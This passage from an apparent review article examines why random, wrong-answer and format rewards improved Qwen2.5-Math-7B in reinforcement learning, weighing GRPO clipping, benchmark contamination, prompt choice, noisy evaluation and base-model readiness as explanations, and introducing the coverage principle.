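Correct rewards also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use more code at first, but after 150 steps the share of answers using code had fallen to 47 per cent, compared with 82 per cent under coin-toss rewards. The correctly rewarded model was 13 points more accurate at that stage. Its plain-language answers had also improved, so it had apparently learned more than when to write Python.

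The team then tried to control the habit through the reward, by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 per cent of its answers. The two mathematics models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening. Other models improved little.

Discouraging code gave a more complicated result. The team combined three of its rewards with a rule that an answer containing "python" earned nothing:

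- The format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so its benefit seems to have depended on code.
- The wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, though less well on AMC and AIME problems.
- The correct-answer reward still produced gains.

Code reasoning therefore explains much of the improvement, but not all of it. Avoiding repetition also helped. Qwen's mathematics models were prone to repeating themselves, and they improved when the team rewarded any answer in which no string appeared more than ten times. The researchers do not report a coin-toss run with code discouraged, so the evidence linking code to the coin-toss gains is that code use and accuracy rose together.

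The no-code rule also produced gains outside the Qwen family. Rewards for format and for wrong answers had made the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 worse, but with the rule added they improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. That model used code in almost every answer and used it badly. A crude reward can help such a model if it happens to discourage a method the model uses badly.

These experiments support the conclusion that a reward with no information about correctness can bring out a useful habit that the base model already has. This is an extreme case of elicitation, and it fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well. It gives less support to the idea that a strong base model is enough, because the model must already have the habit and the habit must be useful.

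### A starting score that depends on the prompt

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4 per cent with Alibaba's default prompt, an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. Shao and colleagues tried four other prompts on the untrained model, including one from Zeng and colleagues' *SimpleRL-Zoo*, one from a study of evaluation methods, and a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin used as placeholder text.

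| Prompt | MATH-500 | Answers in a format the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The label "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the study of evaluation methods | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Lorem ipsum | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Prompting with meaningless text raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, which is within two points of the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards. The team adds that other randomly chosen texts do not always help. Formatting explains only part of the differences between prompts, since the prompt that produced the most readable answers did not produce the highest score.

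Much of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards could have been achieved without training, by changing the prompt. Random rewards look nearly as good as correct ones when measured from the default prompt, but from the best prompt they add about 2 points, compared with about 10 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* likewise finds that the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely bring it up to the score it had before training when no template was used.

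The comparison with the lorem ipsum score slightly understates the gain from reinforcement learning, because the team chose the best of several prompts by looking at the test scores. But the default prompt is a poor baseline too. Models trained with the default, "Math Problem" and *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompts finished with similar scores, although they had started up to 14 points apart. A paper that used the default prompt would have reported the largest gain for roughly the same final score.

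*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, reviews seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the seven gave starting scores far below the official or standardised ones, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more careful reading of the answers could have produced the same improvement without training.

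Some of Qwen's large gains may only make up for an unsuitable prompt, as the Singapore team's template tests also suggested. This objection applies less to comparisons of final scores, where Qwen usually still scores higher.

### One training example

Two other methods that seemed to need almost no supervision had also succeeded mainly on Qwen models. In the more striking case, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025). Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

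One of the most effective training problems asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it and failed mainly at the final cube root. The official answer, 12.8, is slightly off, since the true value is about 12.7. The model soon solved this problem almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand training steps. Almost every problem the researchers tried raised the MATH-500 score by 30 points or more, except those so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

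A single problem about a sail cannot have taught the model algebra, geometry and number theory. The researchers see the result as support for the view that base models already have considerable reasoning ability. They also found that much of the improvement could come from fixing the answer format, whether training used one example or the full set.

The training included an *entropy loss*, a term that pushes a model towards more varied output. Training with this term alone, without any reward, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 27.4 points. This gain is close to the one from random rewards, which also give the model no information about the answers.

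### One example and test-time training on other families

Shao and colleagues trained all ten of their models on the sail problem. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, but with few exceptions the models from other families gained nothing.

They also tested *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which trains a model on the test questions without using their answers. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Unlike the labels for the majority-vote reward above, these change as the model improves. TTRL produced strong gains on the Qwen models and, again with few exceptions, little or no gain on other models.

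The set-up may have exaggerated the contrast. Shao and colleagues left out the entropy loss and used the same problem for every model, although the original work suggests that different models need different problems. Such choices can have a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8 per cent on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' one-example run, while the model that Wang, Yang and colleagues released scored 71.2 per cent. For TTRL, Shao and colleagues kept the original settings and did not tune them for each new model.

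The original one-example paper also reports substantial gains on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and similar benefits from the entropy loss alone. The two papers share some authors, so their conflicting results are more a sign of how much the outcome depends on the details than of a dispute between rival groups. It seems safe to say that these methods work much more easily on Qwen, but not that they work only there.

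### Gains outside the Qwen family

Later work has weakened the contrast for random rewards too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Some of the models had been distilled from stronger ones, so not all of these results concern base models. Like most of the earlier work, the paper focuses on MATH-500.

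*Probe with Participation Trophies* is more useful here because it follows one model, OLMo 2 7B, through its training. The researchers tested the model on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. Later, correct rewards began to work, but random ones still helped little. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

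In one experiment, the team took a checkpoint from early in mid-training that solved 13.5 per cent of the problems, saved a set of its answers, and trained it on them with random rewards in 16 separate runs. The average gain was 13.7 points, but the best run reached 57.0 per cent. With so much variation, researchers who make only one or two runs per model could easily conclude that OLMo does not respond to random rewards.

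These results suggest that Qwen had been through the right kind of late training and is less of an exception than it seemed. All the OLMo checkpoints have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the change. The order in which the rewards began to work also suggests that learning from random rewards requires a better-prepared base model than learning from correct rewards. A developer who has a program to check answers can therefore start with a weaker model than the Qwen experiments might suggest.

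## Why random rewards helped: memorised tests, the algorithm or the base model

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores must have another source. Researchers have proposed four: the clip term in GRPO, test problems the model had memorised, its existing accuracy, and how readily it improves with training, which its benchmark scores don't show. If memorised test problems explain most of the gain, the random-reward results provide almost no evidence about strong base models.

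### How clipping can favour what a model already prefers

Suppose coin tosses reward 8 of 16 answers. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each rewarded answer gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. Every answer had the same chance of either result, so its expected advantage is zero. Without clipping, training would push the model in random directions that cancel out on average.

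The clip term upsets this balance. A GRPO run often makes several updates with the same batch of answers, and by the later updates the token probabilities have already moved. As in GRPO's formula, $\rho$ compares the current probability with the original one, here for a single token. Once $\rho$ rises above $1+\varepsilon$, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones. Below $1-\varepsilon$, it does the opposite. Under random rewards, the average push on a token is therefore

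$$\text{average push} = \begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. Clipping pulls a token back towards its starting probability whenever it strays too far. This would treat all tokens alike, except that a probability can't exceed 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits for three tokens are:

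| Starting probability | Clipping pulls it up if it falls below | Clipping pulls it down if it rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 (impossible) |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Shao and colleagues use the token in the first row as their example. Clipping can raise its probability but never lower it, so the probability tends to rise over many updates. The same is true of any token whose probability starts above about 0.83. Training this way makes a model more likely to write what it already tended to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was often Python.

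To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one run they switched it off in the software, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch of answers, which keeps $\rho$ at 1 so clipping never applies. With clipping, random rewards raised both accuracy and the use of code. None of the unclipped runs reproduced this within 650 steps. Further unclipped runs with other seeds improved or worsened by chance, with little or no improvement on average.

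Shao and colleagues have become more confident in this explanation. In the first version of their paper, in June 2025, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In a revised abstract of February 2026, they give clipping as the explanation and add that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without "genuine capability improvements".

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reached a similar view by changing the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO and REBEL, two methods designed to follow the true average direction of improvement, which is zero when rewards are random. Performance stayed flat under random rewards and rose only when the team rewarded correct answers. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed performance a great deal, and GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

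They also tried GRPO on a non-language problem, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely to be chosen at the start, while a plain policy-gradient method did not. So GRPO can favour one option even when the average rewards are equal, though this doesn't show that the effect is large enough to explain a 21-point gain.

### The case against clipping

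Chen and colleagues think clipping is far too weak to explain the gain. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculate that, for their settings, the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

This calculation is a weaker objection than it looks, because it compares sizes but not directions. Under random rewards, the larger part points a different way each time and should mostly average out over hundreds of steps, while a small bias that always points the same way adds up.

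Their experiments are a more serious objection. Across several runs of the random-reward training, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Its output became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in either case. One Llama model distilled from R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training. Its updates then grew out of control and its performance collapsed at around step 150, so clipping is still useful for keeping training stable.

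The two teams therefore disagree about what happens on average when clipping is off. Their settings were similar but not identical, and both saw large differences between runs that differed only in the random seed. With so few runs, neither average is reliable. Clipping probably biases training towards a model's existing habits, but a model can apparently improve without that bias.

### Test problems that Qwen could complete from memory

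A team at Fudan University argues in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that memorised tests are the main reason random rewards helped. The researchers gave models the beginning of a test problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers $n>1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

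The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60 per cent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Minerva (university-level science and mathematics) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

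This pattern is hard to explain without contamination. Llama completed almost none of the problems, so the missing words were not easy to guess. Qwen's success also disappeared on problems released after the Qwen models. Short gaps are weaker evidence, because Llama completed 17.8 per cent of MATH-500 when only the last fifth of each problem was missing.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. Some of its continuations included full solutions, a few with Python code, so its training text may have contained the problems together with worked solutions. If so, the code could be part of what the model remembers, and memory and code reasoning are not always rival explanations.

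### Random rewards on arithmetic that no model has seen

To rule out memorisation, the Fudan team wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on another 300, with separate runs for 5-step and 10-step expressions.

Many of the answers are long decimals, which the model almost never gets exactly right. The team therefore replaced the usual reward of 1 or 0 for correctness with one that depends on how close the model's answer $a$ is to the true value $b$:

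$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\delta},\,1\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An exact answer scores 1, and an answer with large absolute and relative errors scores 0.

With this reward, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Results improved slightly on 5-step expressions, which the team attributes to the model learning the format, but these improvements faded on 10-step ones. Performance collapsed when the team rewarded only wrong answers.

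The researchers conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this less directly than they suggest, because long decimal arithmetic is not just new. Unlike competition mathematics, it also leaves little room for choosing a better method, which was how Qwen gained much of its accuracy on MATH-500. New competition problems would be a fairer test. The AIME 2025 results come closer to that and also support the researchers' conclusion, since spurious rewards changed Qwen's score by at most 4.5 points.

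Some evidence also suggests that Qwen had learned more than a list of answers. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model could still solve familiar benchmark problems with the numbers changed. A model that had memorised only the final answers would fail at this, but Qwen may still have memorised the method.

### The search for memorised answers inside the network

If Qwen had memorised the answers, it is unclear why it didn't give them before training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that spurious rewards switch on a shortcut from a question to its stored answer. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

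The first clue came from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. As Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of the questions and answers. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen was therefore getting better at producing these particular answers even as it got worse at modelling language in general.

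The team then traced the effect to particular layers of the network. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately and seems to store much of a model's knowledge. They copied the trained model's internal activity into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much accuracy this restored. Copying MLP activity restored more than copying attention activity did. The gain remained large up to layers 18 to 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that the following layers adapt to it.

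Undoing the training in those layers removed part of the gain. Restoring the original MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered the trained model's accuracy on supposedly memorised MATH-500 problems from 98 to 86 per cent. Restoring them in layers 21 and 22 instead lowered it by 6 points. Neither change affected accuracy on LiveMathBench, which the team used as its uncontaminated control.

The weak point is the team's test for memorised problems. It counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the spurious training and right afterwards, but any other cause of improvement, such as a better format or a better method, would produce the same pattern. The team also treats Minerva as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4 per cent of the Minerva problems in the Fudan test. In the layer experiments, the model solved 78 per cent of the supposedly leaked MATH-500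 problems before the spurious training, although the team's definition required it to get them wrong at that stage.

Yan and colleagues give a rough idea of how many gains depend on the shortcut. They built a detector for prompts that seem to trigger it, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever the detector fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. About 85 per cent of the gains remained, though a stronger intervention might have reversed more. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

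Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The team attributes this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. So the researchers who make the strongest case for memorised answers also find a small effect that doesn't depend on memorisation.

### Noisy tests and low starting scores

Even without contamination, scores on these benchmarks can be unreliable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. On AIME 2024, scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests as small as AIME.

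They then retested many published models under one procedure, with the best settings for each. Three of the models came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
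| Alibaba's post-trained version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

The untrained model scored 15 points higher on MATH-500 than in Shao and colleagues' experiments, which again suggests that much of the gain from random rewards came from a low starting score. The gains from correct rewards also shrank, to 12 to 15 points, but were still much too large to be noise.

On AIME 2025, none of the three trained models clearly beat the untrained one. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the older tests. Contamination could also explain the result, as could the test's difficulty, because a model that solves two or three of 30 problems has to improve a lot before the difference is visible.

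Open Reasoner Zero, which another project trained by reinforcement learning from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, was the one clear success on the newer test. It scored 15.7 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 0.0 for the base model and 7.3 for Alibaba's post-trained version. Poor measurement therefore accounts for much of the apparent gains from random rewards, but it can't account for the gains from zero RL with correct rewards.

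### The accuracy a model already has

Chen and colleagues noticed that models with high starting scores improved smoothly under random rewards, while models that started near 50 per cent swung up and down. They explain this by looking at how often a coin toss gets the reward wrong. Suppose $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct. The coin toss will reward some of the wrong answers and fail to reward some of the correct ones. The team defines the damage $\Delta$ as the total advantage that the correct answers would have received under correct rewards, minus what they receive from the coin toss (in both cases before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). Its mean and variance are

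$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

With 16 answers, the mean damage is 4 when 8 are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are correct. The variance falls in the same proportion, so training should be steadier for a model that usually answers correctly.

The formula explains the smoother curves, but not why a model improves. The mean damage equals the total advantage that correct answers would have received under correct rewards, for any $n_c$. On average, the coin toss therefore gives correct answers no advantage. The formula also gives the same result for a model with 1 correct answer in 16 as for a model with 15. Chen and colleagues use another theorem to distinguish strong models from weak ones. It shows that less of a strong model's damage comes from rewarding wrong answers.

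Their experiments fit the idea that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. The distilled Llama model and Alibaba's QwQ improved, but the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve as much. The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. When the team replaced the usual training set with past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much, while the two stronger models still improved steadily early in training.

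These results show that contamination alone is not enough for random rewards to help, since the small Qwen model gained little even though it is probably contaminated too. Chen and colleagues also present the results as evidence that random rewards work without contamination. The distilled Llama model's gains don't prove this, because both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

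Some of the distilled Llama model's improvement could also have come from learning to finish its answers within the token limit. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, started at 65.6 per cent on MATH-500, and the team limited its answers to 8,192 tokens during training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9 per cent for a distilled Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters that could write up to 32,768 tokens, and they found that cutting answers short lowers scores considerably.

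### Two checkpoints with identical answers and rewards

In an ordinary run, a stronger model also writes better answers, so it is hard to tell whether the model or its answers make the difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* separates the two using two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The researchers saved a set of answers from each checkpoint and assigned them random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, so each received the same answers with the same rewards.

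The test consisted of newly generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs of 500 updates:

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that trained on them | Score before | Best run | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
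| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The best runs gained a lot, but the mean gains range only from 0.6 to 13.7 points. The run that reached 80.0 per cent is especially misleading. It gained 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs (a mean of 4.5), so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average. In the last row the improvement was much more widespread, and the mean gain would still be close to 12 points without the best run.

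The safest comparison is therefore between the two learners trained on the mid-training checkpoint's answers. One gained 13.7 points and the other 2.9. Chen and colleagues' count of wrongly rewarded answers can't explain this difference, because the count was the same for both. It also doesn't predict large gains for a model that gets 13.5 per cent of problems right.

The experiment doesn't fully control for accuracy, since one learner started 11 points above the other. The limits of the scale may also have raised the averages. A score of 13.5 per cent can fall by at most 13.5 points but rise by more than 80, so large random changes would tend to produce an average gain.

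The same study also compared two OLMo checkpoints trained with correct rewards. Both solved 3.5 per cent of the problems before training, but in their best runs one reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent. A base model's score before training can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will improve. The researchers use *reachability* to mean how far, and how readily, a model can improve under a given kind of training with a given budget.

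### Training on problems made of random tokens

If random rewards bring out an ability the model already has, the model may not need real problems to practise on. The team tested this with a checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which solved 20.5 per cent of the word problems. They replaced every training question with random tokens and again assigned rewards at random. One version kept the prompt's instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a separate line, while the other used an entirely random prompt.

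With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent on real word problems. Without it, every measurement in every run stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Neither version of the training included actual mathematics or a reward that indicated which answers were right, so the model must already have been able to do the arithmetic. The researchers report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

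The instruction named the subject, asked for written reasoning and specified where the answer should go. The model may have learned little more than to follow this layout consistently. The researchers also suggest that training may only have taught the model a more reliable way of generating answers. Either way, training clearly elicited abilities the model already had.

### Three stages of response

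The team also trained checkpoints from throughout OLMo 2's development in the usual way, with each model learning from its own answers. It describes three stages:

| Stage | Example checkpoint | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens of pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens, the end of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
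| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Large, but no mean given | 26.8 points |

The boundary between the first two stages is the better supported of the two. All the runs with correct rewards at the end of pretraining started at 2.5 per cent and finished between 61.5 and 90.5 per cent.

The third stage is much less reliable. Four of the eight random-reward runs at the example checkpoint reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, and the other four gained little or nothing on average. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. "Autodidactic" therefore describes an ability the model showed only intermittently after mid-training began.

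The timing depends on the task and the model. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards could bring OLMo 2 to 97.5 per cent on looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5 per cent on the word problems. Large gains from random rewards appeared later in mid-training in Olmo 3 7B than in OLMo 2, and the researchers never saw them in the checkpoints of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

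The dormant checkpoint had been trained on 34 billion tokens and still didn't respond to correct rewards. Bansal and colleagues saw some gains on GSM8K after only 4 billion tokens, but their text was rich in mathematics, whereas OLMo 2 had been trained mostly on general web text at this stage. This compares different projects, but it suggests that a token count means little unless we know what the tokens contained.

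The team found a similar order with supervised fine-tuning. Training on complete solutions began to help at earlier checkpoints, while training with the numbers masked worked best at later ones. Supervised fine-tuning has no clip term, so clipping can't be causing the stages.

### How the explanations fit together

The clipping and contamination explanations are compatible. Clipping favours tokens that are already probable, and a memorised solution consists largely of such tokens. *Reasoning or Memorization?* makes this argument. Random rewards brought no gain on its 10-step arithmetic problems, where typical tokens had a probability of about 0.5. Clipping has almost no net effect at that probability. Clipping could also reinforce a habit such as writing Python in the same way as a memorised answer. On this account, the algorithm slightly reinforces whatever earlier training made probable.

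The explanations are compatible as long as none is treated as complete. Contamination can't be the only cause, because OLMo 2 sometimes improved on newly generated problems. Clipping doesn't seem to be necessary, if Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs are representative. The quality of the sampled answers can't fully explain the gains either, since two checkpoints learned different amounts from the same answers. For Qwen on MATH-500, the most likely explanation is a mixture of memorised material, useful habits and a prompt that had lowered the untrained model's score. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

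Each cause has a different implication for the claim that simple post-training needs a strong base model. To the extent that Qwen was recalling test problems, its gains show only that it had seen the test and should not count as evidence for the claim. To the extent that training was strengthening good habits, the base model needs to have those habits already, and results from OLMo 2 suggest that mid-training can help supply them without a larger model. If Chen and colleagues are right, the base model should meet the demanding requirement of already solving most of its training problems. But their argument applies to rewards that carry no information. With correct rewards, OLMo 2 gained 79.5 points from a checkpoint that solved one problem in 40.

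## Must the base model already solve the task sometimes?

In the OLMo 2 experiments, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers improved a checkpoint that had solved only one word problem in 40. A base model therefore doesn't have to be good at a task before reinforcement learning can help. But when the reward is all-or-nothing, the model must succeed occasionally, and its success rate greatly affects how much compute training takes.

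### The cost of rare successes

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group fails, because all the advantages are then zero. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

The table shows this for three success rates. The first is R1-Zero's starting rate on AIME, and the last two columns use R1-Zero's batches of 32 questions with 16 answers each.

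| Success rate per attempt | Groups with a correct answer | Such groups per training step | Answers written per such group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% | 30 | 17 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 | 108 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 1 every 20 steps | 10,000 |

At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the model has to write nearly 600 times as many answers for each useful group as it does at 15.6 per cent. Larger groups don't help much, because a model with a low success rate $p$ needs about $1/p$ attempts per success whatever the group size.

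During a successful run, the model needs fewer attempts per correct answer over time, because each rewarded answer makes the next success a little more likely. An average success rate can also be misleading, because a model that averages 1 per cent may solve a few questions a quarter of the time and the rest almost never. It can start learning from those few, and what it learns may help with the others.

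### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a formal account of what a base model needs. They compare the model, $\hat\pi$, with a reference distribution $\pi$, which in most of their theory is the distribution that produced the pretraining data. The *coverage profile* is

$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr\big[\,\hat\pi(y\mid x)\le \pi(y\mid x)/N\,\big]$$

$x$ is a random prompt, and $y$ is a response to it drawn from the reference distribution. The formula gives the share of these responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the reference distribution, so a small value means good coverage. Suppose a solution has a probability of 10 per cent under the reference distribution and 0.1 per cent under the model. The ratio is 100, so the model covers this solution at $N=200$ but not at $N=50$.

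$N$ corresponds to the number of attempts. *Best-of-N sampling* draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. When a program can check the answers, this succeeds whenever at least one answer is right, so its success rate is pass@N. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that with roughly $N$ samples, the method falls short of a good reference policy by an amount of the same order as $\text{Cov}_N$. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling. For GRPO, they say only that researchers believe some form of coverage is necessary but understand the relationship less well.

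The theory assumes that good responses to the task appear reasonably often in the pretraining data. Next-token prediction is unlikely to give a model coverage of responses that its training text lacks, which fits the evidence from Qwen and Llama that the choice of data matters.

A lower pretraining loss does not guarantee better coverage. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$, while coverage depends on how often that ratio is very large. Consider two invented models:

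- Model A makes every good response about 7 times less likely than the reference distribution does. Its average log ratio is 2.
- Model B matches the reference distribution on 90 per cent of good responses but makes the other 10 per cent about 22,000 times less likely. Its average log ratio is 1.

Model B has the lower loss. At $N=16$, however, model A covers every good response and model B misses a tenth of them.

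Chen, Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The models' divergence from the data distribution kept falling during training, but their coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted pass@N better than divergence did. They also prove that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, so longer pretraining should usually help. In the chess study, pretraining loss predicted the scores after reinforcement learning almost perfectly. That is compatible with these results because all of the chess models had learned from the same kind of data.

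The coverage profile of an ordinary language model can't be measured directly because the true probabilities of the training text are unknown, but developers can use pass@k as a substitute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) evaluates base models on hard problems by sampling many answers without worked examples in the prompt, partly because base models make so many formatting errors.

### Raising and suppressing a starting probability

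Clay and colleagues tested the principle by changing how likely a model was to produce a target before reinforcement learning began. Their first target was the film line that starts "life is like a box of chocolates". They made two copies of each of four Qwen models. They fine-tuned one copy on a mixture of film quotations, a fifth of which were the target, and trained the other to avoid it. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only answers that contained the complete line.

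The table shows how often each model produced the line in 10,000 samples:

| Model | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Raised copy, before | Raised copy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All four suppressed copies started and finished at 0.00 per cent.

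The starting probability mattered much more than model size. The largest model learned nothing when unaltered because it never produced the line. The smallest learned it well after fine-tuning had raised its starting probability to about 8 per cent. The unaltered Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. Rare successes slowed Qwen3-1.7B's learning but did not prevent it. The model rose from 0.48 to 10.0 per cent, although Clay and colleagues describe it as having failed entirely.

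Reciting a line takes no reasoning, so the team repeated the experiment with a problem from AIME 2025. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through Alibaba's post-training. These are its success rates over 128 attempts:

| Training | Raised copy | Unaltered | Suppressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
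| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Reward with credit for steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.0% |

The unaltered model's weak result with the first reward is a little surprising, because at a success rate of 3.9 per cent, nearly half of all groups of 16 answers would contain a correct one. A shortage of successes therefore probably explains only part of the result, and the length of the run or its settings may also have contributed.

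### Credit for partial progress

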